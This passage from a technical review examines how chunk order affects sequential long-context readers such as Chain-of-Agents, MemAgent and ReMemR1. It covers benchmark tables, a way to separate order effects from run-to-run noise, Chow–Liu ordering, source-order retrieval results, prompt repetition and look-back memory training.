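| MuSiQue | 34.16 | 36.97 | 40.78 | 38.82 | 39.17 | 42.37 |
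| NarrativeQA | 21.59 | 24.47 | 25.56 | 21.58 | 26.58 | 25.47 |
| Qasper | 37.42 | 39.23 | 39.15 | 36.24 | 38.09 | 37.65 |
| QuALITY | 64.60 | 65.00 | 68.60 | 62.80 | 67.60 | 63.40 |
| QMSum | 9.51 | 16.41 | 8.35 | 17.06 | 8.31 | 17.81 |
| RepoBench-P | 38.70 | 49.69 | 35.56 | 46.97 | 35.44 | 52.45 |

On all seven datasets, the judge did better with five random orders than with five repeats, by 3.6 points on MuSiQue and 2.0 on HotpotQA. Voting did better with the repeats on five of the seven, and it failed badly on summaries and code because long answers rarely match exactly. On RepoBench-P, all six practical combinations scored below a single run.

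### Moving a single document

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the 2023 lost-in-the-middle experiment on 500 of its questions, comparing a single call with Chain-of-Agents. The score gap between the best and worst positions for the document containing the answer was 6.13 points (±2.17) for the single call and 4.89 (±1.91) for the chain. They conclude that the chain reduces the position effect.

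The two gaps differ by 1.24 points. If the ± figures are standard errors, that difference has a standard error of about 2.9 points, more than twice its size. Comparing the best position with the worst also inflates both gaps, as in the newer 500-question tests. The experiment therefore doesn't firmly establish that the chain is less sensitive to position.

It is even less informative about chunk order. The original prompts contained at most about 3,000 tokens of passages, so they would fit in one 8,000-token chunk. Unless this experiment used much smaller chunks, the chain had a single worker and no chunks to reorder.

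### Reversing the records in a memory

*RoutePrism* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured order sensitivity more carefully, in assistants that remember facts about their users. The researchers built each memory twice from the same records, once in their original order and once in reverse. The main experiment used 63 questions about 29 users, each with four to seven records. The researchers kept only questions for which two independent readings agreed that the records supported the same answer in any order.

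They concentrated on two simple rules for limiting the memory. One groups records with similar wording and keeps only the latest in each group. The other keeps the three most recent records. Both discard early records by design, regardless of the question.

To separate order from noise, Xu and colleagues had the model answer each question three times from each memory. They then calculated

D = H_between − H_within

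where H_between is how often an answer from the forward memory differs from an answer from the reversed one, and H_within is how often two answers from the same memory differ.

Suppose the model answers "Tervik" with probability 0.8 and "Sund" with probability 0.2 after reading in one order, and with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 after reading in the other. Two answers from different orders disagree with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Two answers from the same order disagree with probability 0.32 in the first case and 0.42 in the second, which averages 0.37. D is therefore 0.25. On average, D equals

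½ Σ (P_f(y) − P_r(y))²

where P_f(y) and P_r(y) are the probabilities of answer y after forward and reverse reading. This is zero when order doesn't affect the probabilities, however noisy the answers are, and 1 when the two orders always produce two different answers.

The table gives results with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the answering model. Brackets contain 95% intervals. The last four rows cover only questions in which reordering displaced exactly one record that supported the answer. There were 33 such questions for the grouping rule and 36 for the recency rule.

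| | Last in each group | Three most recent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of kept records that both orders kept | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| D | 0.53 (0.36 to 0.69) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) |
| Change in accuracy from reversing, in points | +44 (+26 to +61) | +3 (−18 to +24) |
| Accuracy with the supporting record | 88% | 94% |
| Accuracy without it | 21% | 27% |
| Accuracy after putting it back | 88% | 92% |
| Accuracy with an unhelpful record instead | 28% | 17% |

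Order had a large effect on the answers under both rules. But with the recency rule, reversing the records changed average accuracy by only 3 points, with an interval that easily includes zero, because the model gained about as many correct answers as it lost. The small differences in the Chain-of-Agents scores could therefore hide a larger number of changed answers.

The last four rows show why the answers changed. Putting one displaced record back restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, while adding an unhelpful record of the same length did not. Restoring the record also helped the other four models Xu and colleagues tested, but for the small Qwen3-8B they couldn't rule out that an unhelpful record would have helped as much.

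The result also depends on how the researchers rearrange the records. With the grouping rule, they tested full reversal and two milder rearrangements, this time comparing one answer per order, so the figures include some noise. Reversal changed 60% of the answers and raised accuracy by 39 points. Swapping the first and second halves changed 35% of the answers but raised accuracy by only 1 point. An odd-even rearrangement changed 43% and raised accuracy by 18 points. Comparing only forward and reverse reading can therefore mislead readers about how much order matters in general.

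These figures are not estimates for Chain-of-Agents or MemAgent, because a written memory can keep parts of many records and take the question into account, whereas these rules must discard whole records. Xu and colleagues also tested a system that summarises records by topic. Reversing the order changed the wording of its memory, but the memory still drew on mostly the same records.

Order seems to matter much less when a system keeps the original text. *E-mem* (2026) describes a system that stores the raw text in separate segments and sends each question to the segments that seem relevant. At three input sizes, shuffling the HotpotQA documents changed its score from 61.46 to 63.05, from 55.46 to 54.60, and from 55.76 to 56.17. This system isn't a sequential reader, so an early fact doesn't have to survive a series of updates.

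### Reversing the chain of reasoning

Random shuffling only sometimes puts a fact before the clue that makes it relevant. Shi and colleagues created this situation deliberately to test ReMemR1, their sequential reader that can retrieve earlier versions of its memory. They put the supporting passages for 2WikiMultiHopQA questions in the reverse of the order a reader needs them, and separated successive passages by more than half of the documents in the input. Two such gaps can't fit into one text, so the arrangement as described works only for questions with two supporting passages.

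MemAgent's accuracy fell sharply, and ReMemR1 did much better. In the ordinary test on the same question set, the 7-billion-parameter versions were only 1 to 7 points apart, with ReMemR1 ahead at every input length. Each score came from 128 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. That is too wide to establish a difference at any single length, although ReMemR1's consistent lead is some evidence of one.

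The distant-evidence test changes order and distance together, so it can't show by itself which one makes the answers worse. MemAgent had done well when Yu and colleagues placed facts at opposite ends of the input without reversing the order of the reasoning, which suggests that order matters more here than distance alone.

One of MemAgent's failures follows the same pattern as the Varn Bridge example. The question was which film's director died first, *Is There Justice?* or *The Barrier of Flames*. The first chunk gave the dates of Stuart Paton, who died in 1944, but MemAgent did not store them because nothing yet connected him to either film. Two chunks later, it read that Paton had directed *Is There Justice?*. That chunk also gave the death date of Jack Harvey, the other director, but MemAgent did not store it because the text did not link Harvey to his film until the next chunk. MemAgent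 then drew a confused inference from the death of an unrelated film-maker and chose the wrong film.

ReMemR1 answered this question correctly, but it had kept Paton's dates in its memory since the first chunk, so its success here can't be credited to its ability to look back.

### Putting the explanation last

*MemReread* (Ji, Weng and colleagues, 2026) introduces Global Reasoning, an artificial test in which the explanation of earlier facts comes late. In the counting task, one of two, the model must count the distinct magic anomalies that a facility in City A registered. Entries scattered through the text report a "Category-B logical paradox" at a facility in "Sector-X". A note in the second half explains that Sector-X is in City A and that "Category-B logical paradox" is the official term for a magic anomaly. Similar entries about another place serve as distractors.

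In the tracking task, log entries change the value of a setting that appears under an alias. A late note connects the alias to the setting's real name, and the model has to report the value from the log entry with the highest number.

Ji and colleagues inserted three to ten facts into essays by the programmer Paul Graham. They put the explanatory note at a random point between 50% and 90% of the way through the text and spread the other facts fairly evenly. Each task has 64 examples at every length tested, from 8,000 to a million tokens.

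With models based on Qwen3-4B, the systems ranked as follows:

1. MemAgent did best, ahead of the base model.
2. The base model came second.
3. ReMemR1 did worst, although it can look back at earlier memories.

The researchers also had MemAgent and ReMemR1 answer from their memories after each chunk. MemAgent's accuracy rose steadily, while ReMemR1's fluctuated and sometimes stalled or fell after the model had read the explanatory note. Ji and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant retrieved memories. In one example with ten anomalies to count, ReMemR1 repeatedly searched its old memories for the president of the United States and ended with a count of one. The paper's proposed method, letting a system read the text again, improved both systems' results.

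MemAgent shows that a sequential reader can sometimes keep latent evidence without any special mechanism. In one example of a million tokens, it recorded the events at a facility before their meaning was clear and later counted them correctly. On a much shorter text of 64,000 tokens, it answered 300 instead of 4117. The error again came from selection rather than capacity, because MemAgent had not kept the values recorded under the alias.

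The systems rank differently on the two tests. ReMemR1 beat MemAgent when the evidence was Wikipedia facts in reverse order, but lost to it when the task was to count or track log entries. The model sizes and training runs also differed, so the type of task may not be the only reason. An unfavourable order doesn't reduce performance by the same amount in all sequential readers.

Neither ranking directly measures the effect of chunk order. The Global Reasoning test always puts the explanatory note in the second half, so it can compare systems under a difficult order but can't show how much better each would do if the note came first. Measuring that difference requires testing the systems on the same examples with the note moved to the beginning.

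### Separating order from noise

A clean measurement of order sensitivity in a sequential reader would keep the chunks fixed, try many orders and repeat each order several times. None of the experiments above does all of this with a memory that a language model writes.

Cutting the text into chunks before rearranging them keeps each fact in the same place within its chunk. The prompt should also describe the memory as a summary of the chunks read so far, which is true whatever order the chunks are in.

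Measuring order sensitivity requires testing several orders, because reversal is only one way to rearrange the chunks. Researchers can test all six orders of a three-chunk text, but a 12-chunk text has about 479 million, so they have to test a random sample.

Repeated runs make it possible to subtract the noise. Suppose each order gets R runs, and consider the scores on one question. The variance that comes from order is approximately

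V_order = V_means − V_runs / R

where V_means is the variance of the average scores of the different orders, and V_runs is the average variance between runs in the same order.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time in half of the orders and 40% of the time in the others. This is a large effect, and the variance it causes is 0.04. The variance between runs of the same order, which is noise, is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in the good orders and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 in the bad ones, or 0.20 on average. If each order gets only one run, the total variance is 0.24. Five sixths of that is noise, and one run per order isn't enough to estimate the noise and subtract it. With five runs per order, the average scores have an expected variance of 0.04 + 0.20/5 = 0.08, and subtracting the noise leaves the 0.04 caused by order.

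For Chain-of-Agents, each repeat has to include the whole chain, because a worker can write a different summary each time, and a small difference in the first summary can affect all the later ones. Xu and colleagues could repeat only the final answer because their two rules always produce the same memory from the same sequence of records. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem, because changing the order changes the prompts, and even a trivial change to a prompt can flip an uncertain answer.

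To test latent evidence specifically, researchers could swap the chunk that contains the clue with the chunk that contains the fact it makes relevant, keeping the distance between them and the order of the other chunks the same. Running the test with the two chunks close together and then far apart would separate the effect of order from that of distance.

These experiments take many model calls. Testing ten orders five times each takes 50 runs per question. With 12 chunks, each run needs 12 worker calls and one manager call, for a total of 650 calls per question and 65,000 for a set of 100 questions. With three chunks, testing all six orders five times takes only 120 calls per question, so researchers could measure the effect on short multi-hop texts with far fewer calls than on novels.

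## Can a better chunk order be computed in advance?

Running a sequential reader in several orders takes a lot of computation, and neither voting nor a judge reliably picked out the best run. Working out one promising order before the reading starts takes less. Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft presented a method for this, called Chow–Liu ordering, at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. A program measures how similar the chunks are to each other and links them into a tree. Chain-of-Agents then reads outwards from the chunk that most resembles the question. The method scored higher than document order in all nine of their main comparisons, but most of the gains were small, and six of the nine used a score that doesn't measure whether answers are right.

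### What a good order should do

The simplest computed order is query-similarity order. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. A program embeds the question and every chunk, compares each chunk with the question, and sorts the chunks from most to least similar. The usual measure for two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity:

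cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

It is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

This method scores each chunk separately by how closely it resembles the question. In the Varn Bridge example, the local history chapter may score highest because it is all about the bridge, but it contains neither of the facts the reader needs. The method also doesn't account for the register of engineers becoming useful only after the chapter on bridges. A better order would keep related chunks close together and put a clue before the fact it makes relevant.

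In *PARSER*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested both properties on MemAgent and ReMemR1, the reader that can retrieve its earlier memories. For 512 questions that needed two passages, they kept the passages in logical order and varied the number of unrelated paragraphs between them. Both systems became less accurate as the gap grew. In another test, they built two versions of each 894,000-token document that differed only in the order of the evidence passages. Both systems did much worse when the passages ran against the order of the reasoning.

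A third test placed all the evidence within one tenth of the document. MemAgent did worst when that tenth was just past the middle. Li and colleagues suggest that evidence near the beginning lets the model work out an answer early, so it only has to keep the answer in memory. If so, a good order would group the likely evidence together and put it early.

### The best tree

The method takes its name from a theorem about probability. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

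I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log2(P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)))

The sum runs over all combinations of values. For two unrelated coin tosses, the mutual information is zero. If the second coin always matches the first, it is 1 bit. If it matches 90% of the time, it is about 0.53 bits.

A full description of many related variables quickly becomes too large to store. With 96 yes-or-no variables, there are 2^96 combinations, each with its own probability. A tree is a much smaller description in which each variable depends directly on only one other, its parent:

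P_T(x) = Π P(x_i | x_parent(i))

The root has no parent, so its factor is just its own probability. In 1968, Chow and Liu, in *Approximating Discrete Probability Distributions with Dependence Trees*, worked out which tree comes closest to the true distribution P. They measured closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence and showed that

KL(P ‖ P_T) = Σ H(X_i) − H(X_1, …, X_N) − Σ I(X_i; X_parent(i))

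where H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty. The first two terms are the same for every tree. The best tree is therefore the one whose links have the largest total mutual information, known as a maximum spanning tree.

Finding the best tree is easy, even though N variables can form N^(N−2) trees, because a program only has to sort the pairs of variables. For 23 variables, there are about 4 × 10^28 trees but only 253 pairs. The program goes through the pairs from strongest to weakest, linking each pair unless the link would close a loop, and stops when all the variables are connected.

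Chow and Liu used such trees to recognise handwritten digits from 96 yes-or-no measurements. On about 12,000 test digits, the error rate was 0.42%, compared with 0.90% when the program treated the measurements as unrelated. Linking each measurement to the one before it in the list lowered the error rate only to 0.83%, so most of the benefit came from choosing the right links.

### From the tree to a reading order

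Gupta and colleagues apply this idea to chunks by treating each chunk as a random variable. But a book provides only one copy of each chunk, which isn't enough to estimate any probabilities. They therefore replace mutual information with the cosine similarity of the chunks' embeddings:

1. A program embeds the question and every chunk.
2. It calculates the similarity of every pair of chunks.
3. It builds the maximum spanning tree.
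4. It takes the chunk most similar to the question as the root.
5. It lists the chunks breadth-first, which means the root, then every chunk linked to the root, then every chunk linked to those, and so on.
6. Chain-of-Agents reads the chunks in this order, with the usual prompts.

Gupta and colleagues explain on their project page that the ideal tree would have the answer at its root. Because the answer is unknown before reading begins, they use the chunk nearest the question as the root instead.

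An example with five chunks and invented similarities shows how the order comes about:

| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| C | | | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| D | | | | 0.3 |

The program accepts the links AB (0.8), BD (0.7), BC (0.6) and CE (0.5). These connect all five chunks, so it stops. Suppose B is most similar to the question. Breadth-first reading starts with B, continues with its neighbours A, D and C in that order, and ends with E, which is linked to C. The published algorithm doesn't specify how to order chunks with the same parent, so this example takes the closest first.

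A simpler, greedy method always moves to the unread chunk most similar to the current one. It also goes from B to A, but then it has to continue from A, which has little in common with the remaining chunks. The resulting order is B, A, C, E, D, which puts D last even though it is the second most similar chunk to B.

### Where the theorem stops helping

The theorem guarantees the best approximation to a probability distribution, but not a good reading order. Each step from that approximation to a good reading order adds an assumption.

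An embedding represents a whole chunk as a single list of numbers. It will mostly reflect the chunk's general subject and style, and one sentence about a birthplace will hardly change it. In a novel, most chunks share the same characters and setting, so the similarity between their embeddings may not help much in identifying which chunks are needed together to answer a question.

Even exact mutual information would miss some of the dependencies that matter. Suppose the question is whether two independent coin tosses match, and the results are in different chunks. The reader needs both tosses, but neither alone reveals anything about the other or about the answer, so every pair has zero mutual information. Mutual information is also high between two chunks that repeat the same facts, even though the reader could skip one of them.

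Similarity is also symmetric, so the similarity between the chapter on bridges and the register can't determine which should come first. Only the choice of root gives the order a direction. This may often be enough, because a multi-hop question usually names the starting point of the reasoning. The question about the Varn Bridge names the bridge, so the root will probably be a chunk about it. But if the root is the history chapter, the register may still come before the chapter on bridges.

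*Knowledge Is Not Static* (2026) tests a system that retrieves linked facts and finds some evidence that direction matters. The system's accuracy was 50.1% without any model of order, 50.9% with a fixed rule, and 53.4% with a model that had learned which facts tend to follow which. Shuffling the facts that the full system retrieved lowered accuracy to 48.7%.

The last assumption is that breadth-first reading keeps related chunks close together. This holds in the five-chunk example but not in a wide tree. Suppose 40 chunks form a four-level tree in which every chunk above the bottom level has three children. In breadth-first order, the 13th chunk is the parent of the last three, and a child comes an average of 14 steps after its parent. Depth-first reading, which finishes one branch before starting the next, reduces that average to 3.6 steps.

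Breadth-first reading puts all the chunks linked directly to the root near the beginning. If the method works, this early placement may be a better explanation than closeness. That explanation would also be consistent with MemAgent's good results when all the evidence came early.

### The experiment

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on books and film scripts, with chunks and memories of up to 8,000 tokens each. They used Qwen3-14B, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1, with embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. In the table, the free-answer scores measure answer relevance, and the multiple-choice scores are the percentage of correct choices.

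| Questions | Model | Document order | Query-similarity order | Chow–Liu order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniteBench, free answers | Qwen3-14B | 41.43 | 42.25 | 44.12 |
| | GPT-4.1-mini | 51.94 | 47.96 | 54.35 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 59.03 | 58.56 | 60.68 |
| InfiniteBench, multiple choice | Qwen3-14B | 24.89 | 26.20 | 30.26 |
| | GPT-4.1-mini | 65.22 | 67.39 | 70.29 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 82.84 | 84.33 | 85.07 |
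| NarrativeQA, free answers | Qwen3-14B | 35.72 | 38.26 | 41.23 |
| | GPT-4.1-mini | 50.16 | 50.81 | 52.39 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 57.30 | 55.93 | 58.08 |

Chow–Liu order scored highest in every row. Its advantage over document order ranged from 0.8 to 5.5 points and was smallest for GPT-4.1 on all three question sets. Gupta and colleagues also observe that smaller models benefit most. Newer and stronger models may therefore gain even less.

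The consistency is the best evidence for the method. If the three orders were equally good and the nine comparisons were independent, the chance of one particular order coming first every time would be about one in 20,000. But the comparisons aren't independent, because the three models answered questions from the same sets and the same embeddings determined the order for all of them. An order that happened to suit some of the questions could have helped every model. If only the three sets of questions count as independent, the chance is one in 27.

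### How large the gains are

The headline result is a 10.68% improvement over document order on the multiple-choice questions, averaged from three relative gains: 21.6% for Qwen3-14B, 7.8% for GPT-4.1-mini and 2.7% for GPT-4.1. In percentage points, the average gain is 4.2. Averaging relative gains gives the most weight to Qwen3-14B, which had the lowest starting score.

Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%, almost exactly what Qwen scored in document order. Its score of 30.26% in Chow–Liu order is less than two standard errors above guessing. These scores may understate Qwen's ability, since a reply in the wrong format also counts as an error. Even so, the largest of the three relative gains is Qwen's, and Qwen may barely have been able to do the task.

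The number of correct answers behind each score is not published, but it can be estimated from the percentages. Qwen's scores are consistent with 57, 60 and 69 correct answers out of about 229, the size of the full set. The scores for GPT-4.1-mini are consistent with 90, 93 and 97 out of 138, and those for GPT-4.1 with 111, 113 and 114 out of 134. If these estimates are right, Chow–Liu order led to seven more correct answers than document order for GPT-4.1-mini and three more for GPT-4.1. Compared with query-similarity order, it led to four more for GPT-4.1-mini and one more for GPT-4.1.

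A gain of seven could be luck, depending on how many answers changed in each direction. If seven wrong answers became right and none became wrong, chance would produce a result this lopsided only once in 64 experiments. If 17 became right and 10 became wrong, chance would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. The second case is more plausible, since other experiments have found that reordering changes many answers in both directions.

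Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with other similarity measures: Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a freely available embedding model, and BM25, a formula that scores the words two texts share and gives more weight to rare ones. The scores for document order also differed in these tests. The values in the last column are again calculated.

| Model | Similarity measure | Document order | Query-similarity order | Chow–Liu order | Questions that fit |
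|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3 embeddings | 24.89 | 26.20 | 28.82 | 229 |
| | BM25 | 24.89 | 26.64 | 27.51 | 229 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3 embeddings | 73.26 | 75.58 | 77.91 | 86 |
| | BM25 | 72.83 | 75.00 | 73.90 | 92 |
| GPT-4.1 | Qwen3 embeddings | 82.17 | 83.16 | 85.14 | 101 |
| | BM25 | 82.47 | 83.51 | 84.54 | 97 |

Document order doesn't use a similarity measure, so its score should not change when the measure does. Yet GPT-4.1-mini scored 65.22 with document order in the main experiment and about 73 here, probably because each test used a different selection of questions. If so, the comparisons within each row are still fair, but the choice of questions changed the score by about eight points, more than any of the orders did. The GPT models' results also couldn't be used to compare one similarity measure with another.

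Chow–Liu order came first in five of the six within-row comparisons. The exception was GPT-4.1-mini with BM25, where it led to one fewer correct answer than query-similarity order. Gupta and colleagues attribute the weaker BM25 results to the method's reliance on shared words, which they consider a coarse substitute for mutual information.

### Answer relevance and correct answers

The six free-answer comparisons depend on what answer relevance measures. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, introduced the score. A language model reads the reply and writes n questions that it might be answering. The score is the average similarity between these and the real question q:

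AR = (1/n) Σ sim(q, q_i)

The calculation uses neither a reference answer nor the source text. Es and colleagues state that it "does not take into account factuality", and Ragas' current documentation, *Response Relevancy*, confirms this. The incorrect answer "The designer of the Varn Bridge was born in Sund" would score about as well as the same sentence with the correct town, Tervik.

The score also fits poorly with the prompt in this experiment. Gupta and colleagues told the model to answer a question about the capital of France with "Paris", not a full sentence. The original question is hard to work out from a single word. A model that ignored the instruction and repeated the question's wording could therefore score higher than one that followed it.

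In the original validation, the score agreed with human judgements of relevance 78% of the time, but the less relevant answers in that test were deliberately incomplete. The free-answer gains are therefore weak evidence of more correct answers. The score may still pick up some effects of lost evidence, since a model with nothing useful in memory may give a vague reply. Both question sets come with reference answers, so a language model could have checked each reply against them.

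### Which part of the method helps

To test the tree itself, Gupta and colleagues compared Chow–Liu order with the greedy method on the multiple-choice questions. Chow–Liu order did better for all three models. They argue that the greedy method can move to a similar but irrelevant chunk after a single step, whereas the tree takes all the similarities into account.

Chow–Liu order and the greedy method differ in two ways: Chow–Liu order traverses a tree breadth-first, while the greedy method follows a chain through the full set of similarities. Traversing the same tree depth-first would show whether the breadth-first traversal matters. Sorting the chunks by their similarity to the root would show whether the tree matters, because this order also starts at the root and puts the chunks most similar to it early.

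The experiment also doesn't test a random order, although random order did better than document order on some question sets in the original Chain-of-Agents tests. Without that comparison, one can't tell how much of the gain comes from the tree and how much from abandoning document order.

*MORSE* (2026) shows why this comparison is useful. It studies a system that compresses documents one after another before a model answers from the compressed text. The table gives the share of necessary facts that remained after compression, averaged over three compression levels.

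| Scoring model and questions | Relevance-based order | Random search | MORSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 58.0% | 64.6% | 67.9% |
| OLMo, HotpotQA | 46.2% | 49.1% | 53.5% |
| Qwen, MuSiQue | 65.4% | 69.2% | 71.3% |

Random search beat the relevance-based rule every time and achieved 40 to 67% of the more elaborate method's improvement over that rule. If something similar holds for Chain-of-Agents, trying a few random orders and choosing well among them could work about as well as carefully designing one, though it would take extra computation.

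*MORSE* also separates the order in which the system compresses documents from the order in which the final model sees them. Changing only the compression order to the relevance-based one preserved 9.6 points more of the necessary facts and raised F1 by 5.4 points on average. Changing only the final order raised F1 by 0.05. In this system, almost all of the benefit came from a chunk-order effect rather than a position effect.

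Another missing comparison is with a model that reads the whole book at once. The books in the multiple-choice set average 184,000 tokens, and GPT-4.1 has a context window of about a million, so it could have read most of them in one call. Without that model's score, it isn't clear how much of the lost accuracy a better order recovers.

### The case for source order

Research on retrieval gives a reason to be careful about rearranging a book. Retrieval systems usually put the passages most similar to the question first. Yu, Xu and Akkiraju (*In Defense of RAG in the Era of Long-Context Language Models*, 2024) also selected passages by similarity, but then put them back in their source order. With 192 passages of 128 tokens each, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on InfiniteBench's multiple-choice questions from 81.22% to 88.65%. With only eight passages, the order made little difference.

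Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025), in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, confirmed the result with other models. They used passages of up to 100 tokens and ran each test five times. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the same kind of questions.

| Retrieved text, in tokens | GPT-4o, similarity order | GPT-4o, source order | GPT-4o-mini, similarity order | GPT-4o-mini, source order |
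|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 76.2 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 68.9 |
| 5,000 | 82.6 | 85.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| 10,000 | 86.0 | 90.0 | 76.0 | 84.1 |
| 20,000 | 86.9 | 91.4 | 77.0 | 83.6 |
| 30,000 | 87.8 | 93.1 | 77.8 | 82.5 |
| 40,000 | 86.6 | 91.9 | 77.2 | 81.6 |

Source order was better at every size except the smallest. Laitenberger and colleagues explain that retrieving more passages brings the input closer to the original document, but the result is a shuffled version of that document unless the passages keep their original order.

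Their results on QuALITY test this explanation almost in isolation. Its texts have 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, so nearly everything fits within a limit of 8,000, whatever the order. GPT-4o scored 91.2% with the intact document, 90.4% with the passages in source order, and 85.9% with them in similarity order, so most of the loss came from scrambling the text.

These results don't transfer directly to sequential readers, because all the passages were in one prompt, with no written memory that could lose facts, and they were far smaller than the chunks a sequential reader gets. A prompt of 30,000 tokens holds about 300 passages of 100 tokens, and sorting them by similarity breaks up almost every page. A book of 184,000 tokens makes 23 chunks of 8,000, and rearranging those breaks the text at only 22 places, leaving about 20 pages of continuous prose in each chunk.

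This difference in scale may explain why Gupta and colleagues could rearrange novels without lowering the scores. Reordering should harm stories more than most texts, so the gains are more encouraging than they would be on a collection of unrelated articles. But they didn't test the method on such collections, where it seems most suitable.

Some newer sequential readers use similarity or relevance only to choose chunks, then read them in source order. Liang and colleagues' preview-guided reader works this way, using a selector to pick the chunks. A faster version of MemReread, Ji and colleagues' rereading system, finds the best-matching chunks with BM25 and then restores their original order. This approach avoids having to choose between relevance and continuity, but it can't put a late clue before an early fact.

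### Which texts suit which order

Source order is the safer choice for texts in which each part builds on the one before, such as novels, film scripts, meeting transcripts and mathematical proofs. It is essential for a log or a series of instructions whose result depends on the sequence.

A computed order can help more when the source order is arbitrary, as in a folder of reports, a set of search results or the Wikipedia passages in HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Reordering these documents doesn't interrupt a story, and one document often explains why another matters. Chow–Liu order should help most when the question gives a clear starting point and the related documents share its subject. It should help less when two necessary documents have little in common, or when the question concerns the whole collection and no single chunk is a natural root.

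Laitenberger and colleagues tested only questions about single documents, so their results don't show how to order a collection. One possible compromise is to build the tree from whole documents and read the chunks of each document in their original order. Which document is read first would still depend on the question. A fair test would compare this method's accuracy on multi-hop questions with that of random document orders.

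## Can looking back, rereading or previewing recover what was lost?

No program can always work out a good order in advance, and rearranging a story or a log can damage it. The alternative is to keep the original order and let the model reread the text, search its own earlier memories, search the source, or skim ahead before it starts. Each approach has raised accuracy in some tests. Searching old memories takes little extra computation, but if the model never wrote a fact down, it can recover that fact only from the source.

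### Repeating the input

Rereading helps because the model starts the second pass with information from the first. Arora and colleagues showed that a reader whose memory can hold only the shorter of two lists can still compare them if it reads the input twice. They applied this by giving the model the document and the question, followed by a second copy of both. When the model reaches the second copy, it knows the question and has some record of the document, so it can choose better what to keep.

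The tests covered 16 small models and six tasks that involve finding facts in a text. A single copy of the prompt had up to 1,000 tokens. Average accuracy rose by 11.0 ± 1.3 points, where the 1.3 matches the standard deviation between models. The largest version of Mamba, a recurrent design, went from 42.8% to 52.6%.

Arora and colleagues describe all 16 models as recurrent, but two of those in their results are ordinary attention models, and the average gain is 11.0 points only if they are included. Those two gained 8.6 and 10.0 points, while the 14 recurrent models gained 11.3 on average. An attention model has no fixed-size state that could overflow, so limited memory probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. A more likely explanation, which applies to both kinds of model, is that the model processes the first copy of the document before it has seen the question and the second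 copy afterwards.

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) found a similar benefit in seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the models didn't reason step by step, repeating the prompt significantly raised accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and significantly lowered it in none. It raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.3% to 97.3% on the task of giving the 25th name in a list of 50. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, so the extra length wasn't the cause.

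With step-by-step reasoning, repeating the prompt produced 5 gains, 1 loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues expected this, because models often begin their reasoning by restating parts of the prompt. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so repetition is probably less useful for them.

A third copy sometimes helps further. It often did on Leviathan and colleagues' list tasks, and *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) found that accuracy kept rising with each copy on tasks where a model labels every word. Earlier studies found no gain beyond the second copy on tasks about a text as a whole.

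Repeating a very long prompt takes a lot of compute or is impossible, because both copies have to fit in the context window and the compute needed for attention grows faster than the length. A sequential reader needs only twice as many calls to read the input twice. But it already gets the question with every chunk, so it has less to gain from a second reading than the models in these tests. A second reading can still help it use a clue that came too late the first time.

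### Looking back at earlier memories

ReMemR1, by Shi and colleagues, reads the text once but keeps a copy of every memory it writes. At each chunk, the model writes a new memory and a search query. A program finds the earlier memory that best matches the query and adds it to the next prompt. If r_i is the query that the model writes at step i, the update is

(M_i, r_i) = F(M_(i−1), x_i, q, L(r_(i−1)))

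where L(r) is the stored memory that contains the largest share of the words in r. The model makes one last search before it answers.

MemAgent's training rewards only the final answer. Shi and colleagues add rewards for individual steps:

- The memory reward is the change in the share of the correct answer's words that the memory contains. It is negative if the update drops some of them.
- The look-back reward is the share of the answer's words that the retrieved memory adds to what the current memory and chunk already contain.
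- The format reward is for output that the program can parse.

All runs on a question read the same chunk at the same step, so the program can compare their rewards at that step. If R is the reward for the final answer and S_i is the sum of the step rewards at step i, each update counts as

A_i = 0.8 × (R − average R) + 0.2 × (S_i − average S_i)

With 6,400 documents, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 66.1% with this mixture, 63.3% with only the final reward, and 52.0% when the step rewards had a weight of 0.8.

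The step rewards can teach the model to keep latent evidence, but only if that evidence contains words from the answer. In the Varn Bridge example, storing "Tervik" would earn a reward even before anything connected the town with the bridge. Storing the fact that Marta Oss designed the bridge would earn no reward until the final answer.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the 7-billion-parameter versions. Both systems trained on HotpotQA.

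| Documents | HotpotQA, MemAgent | HotpotQA, ReMemR1 | 2WikiMultiHopQA, MemAgent | 2WikiMultiHopQA, ReMemR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 61.7 | 63.9 |
| 100 | 78.9 | 82.8 | 57.8 | 63.1 |
| 200 | 78.9 | 81.1 | 50.8 | 55.6 |
| 400 | 77.0 | 78.9 | 47.6 | 54.5 |
| 800 | 79.7 | 82.0 | 50.7 | 54.7 |
| 1,600 | 72.1 | 79.7 | 44.5 | 45.4 |
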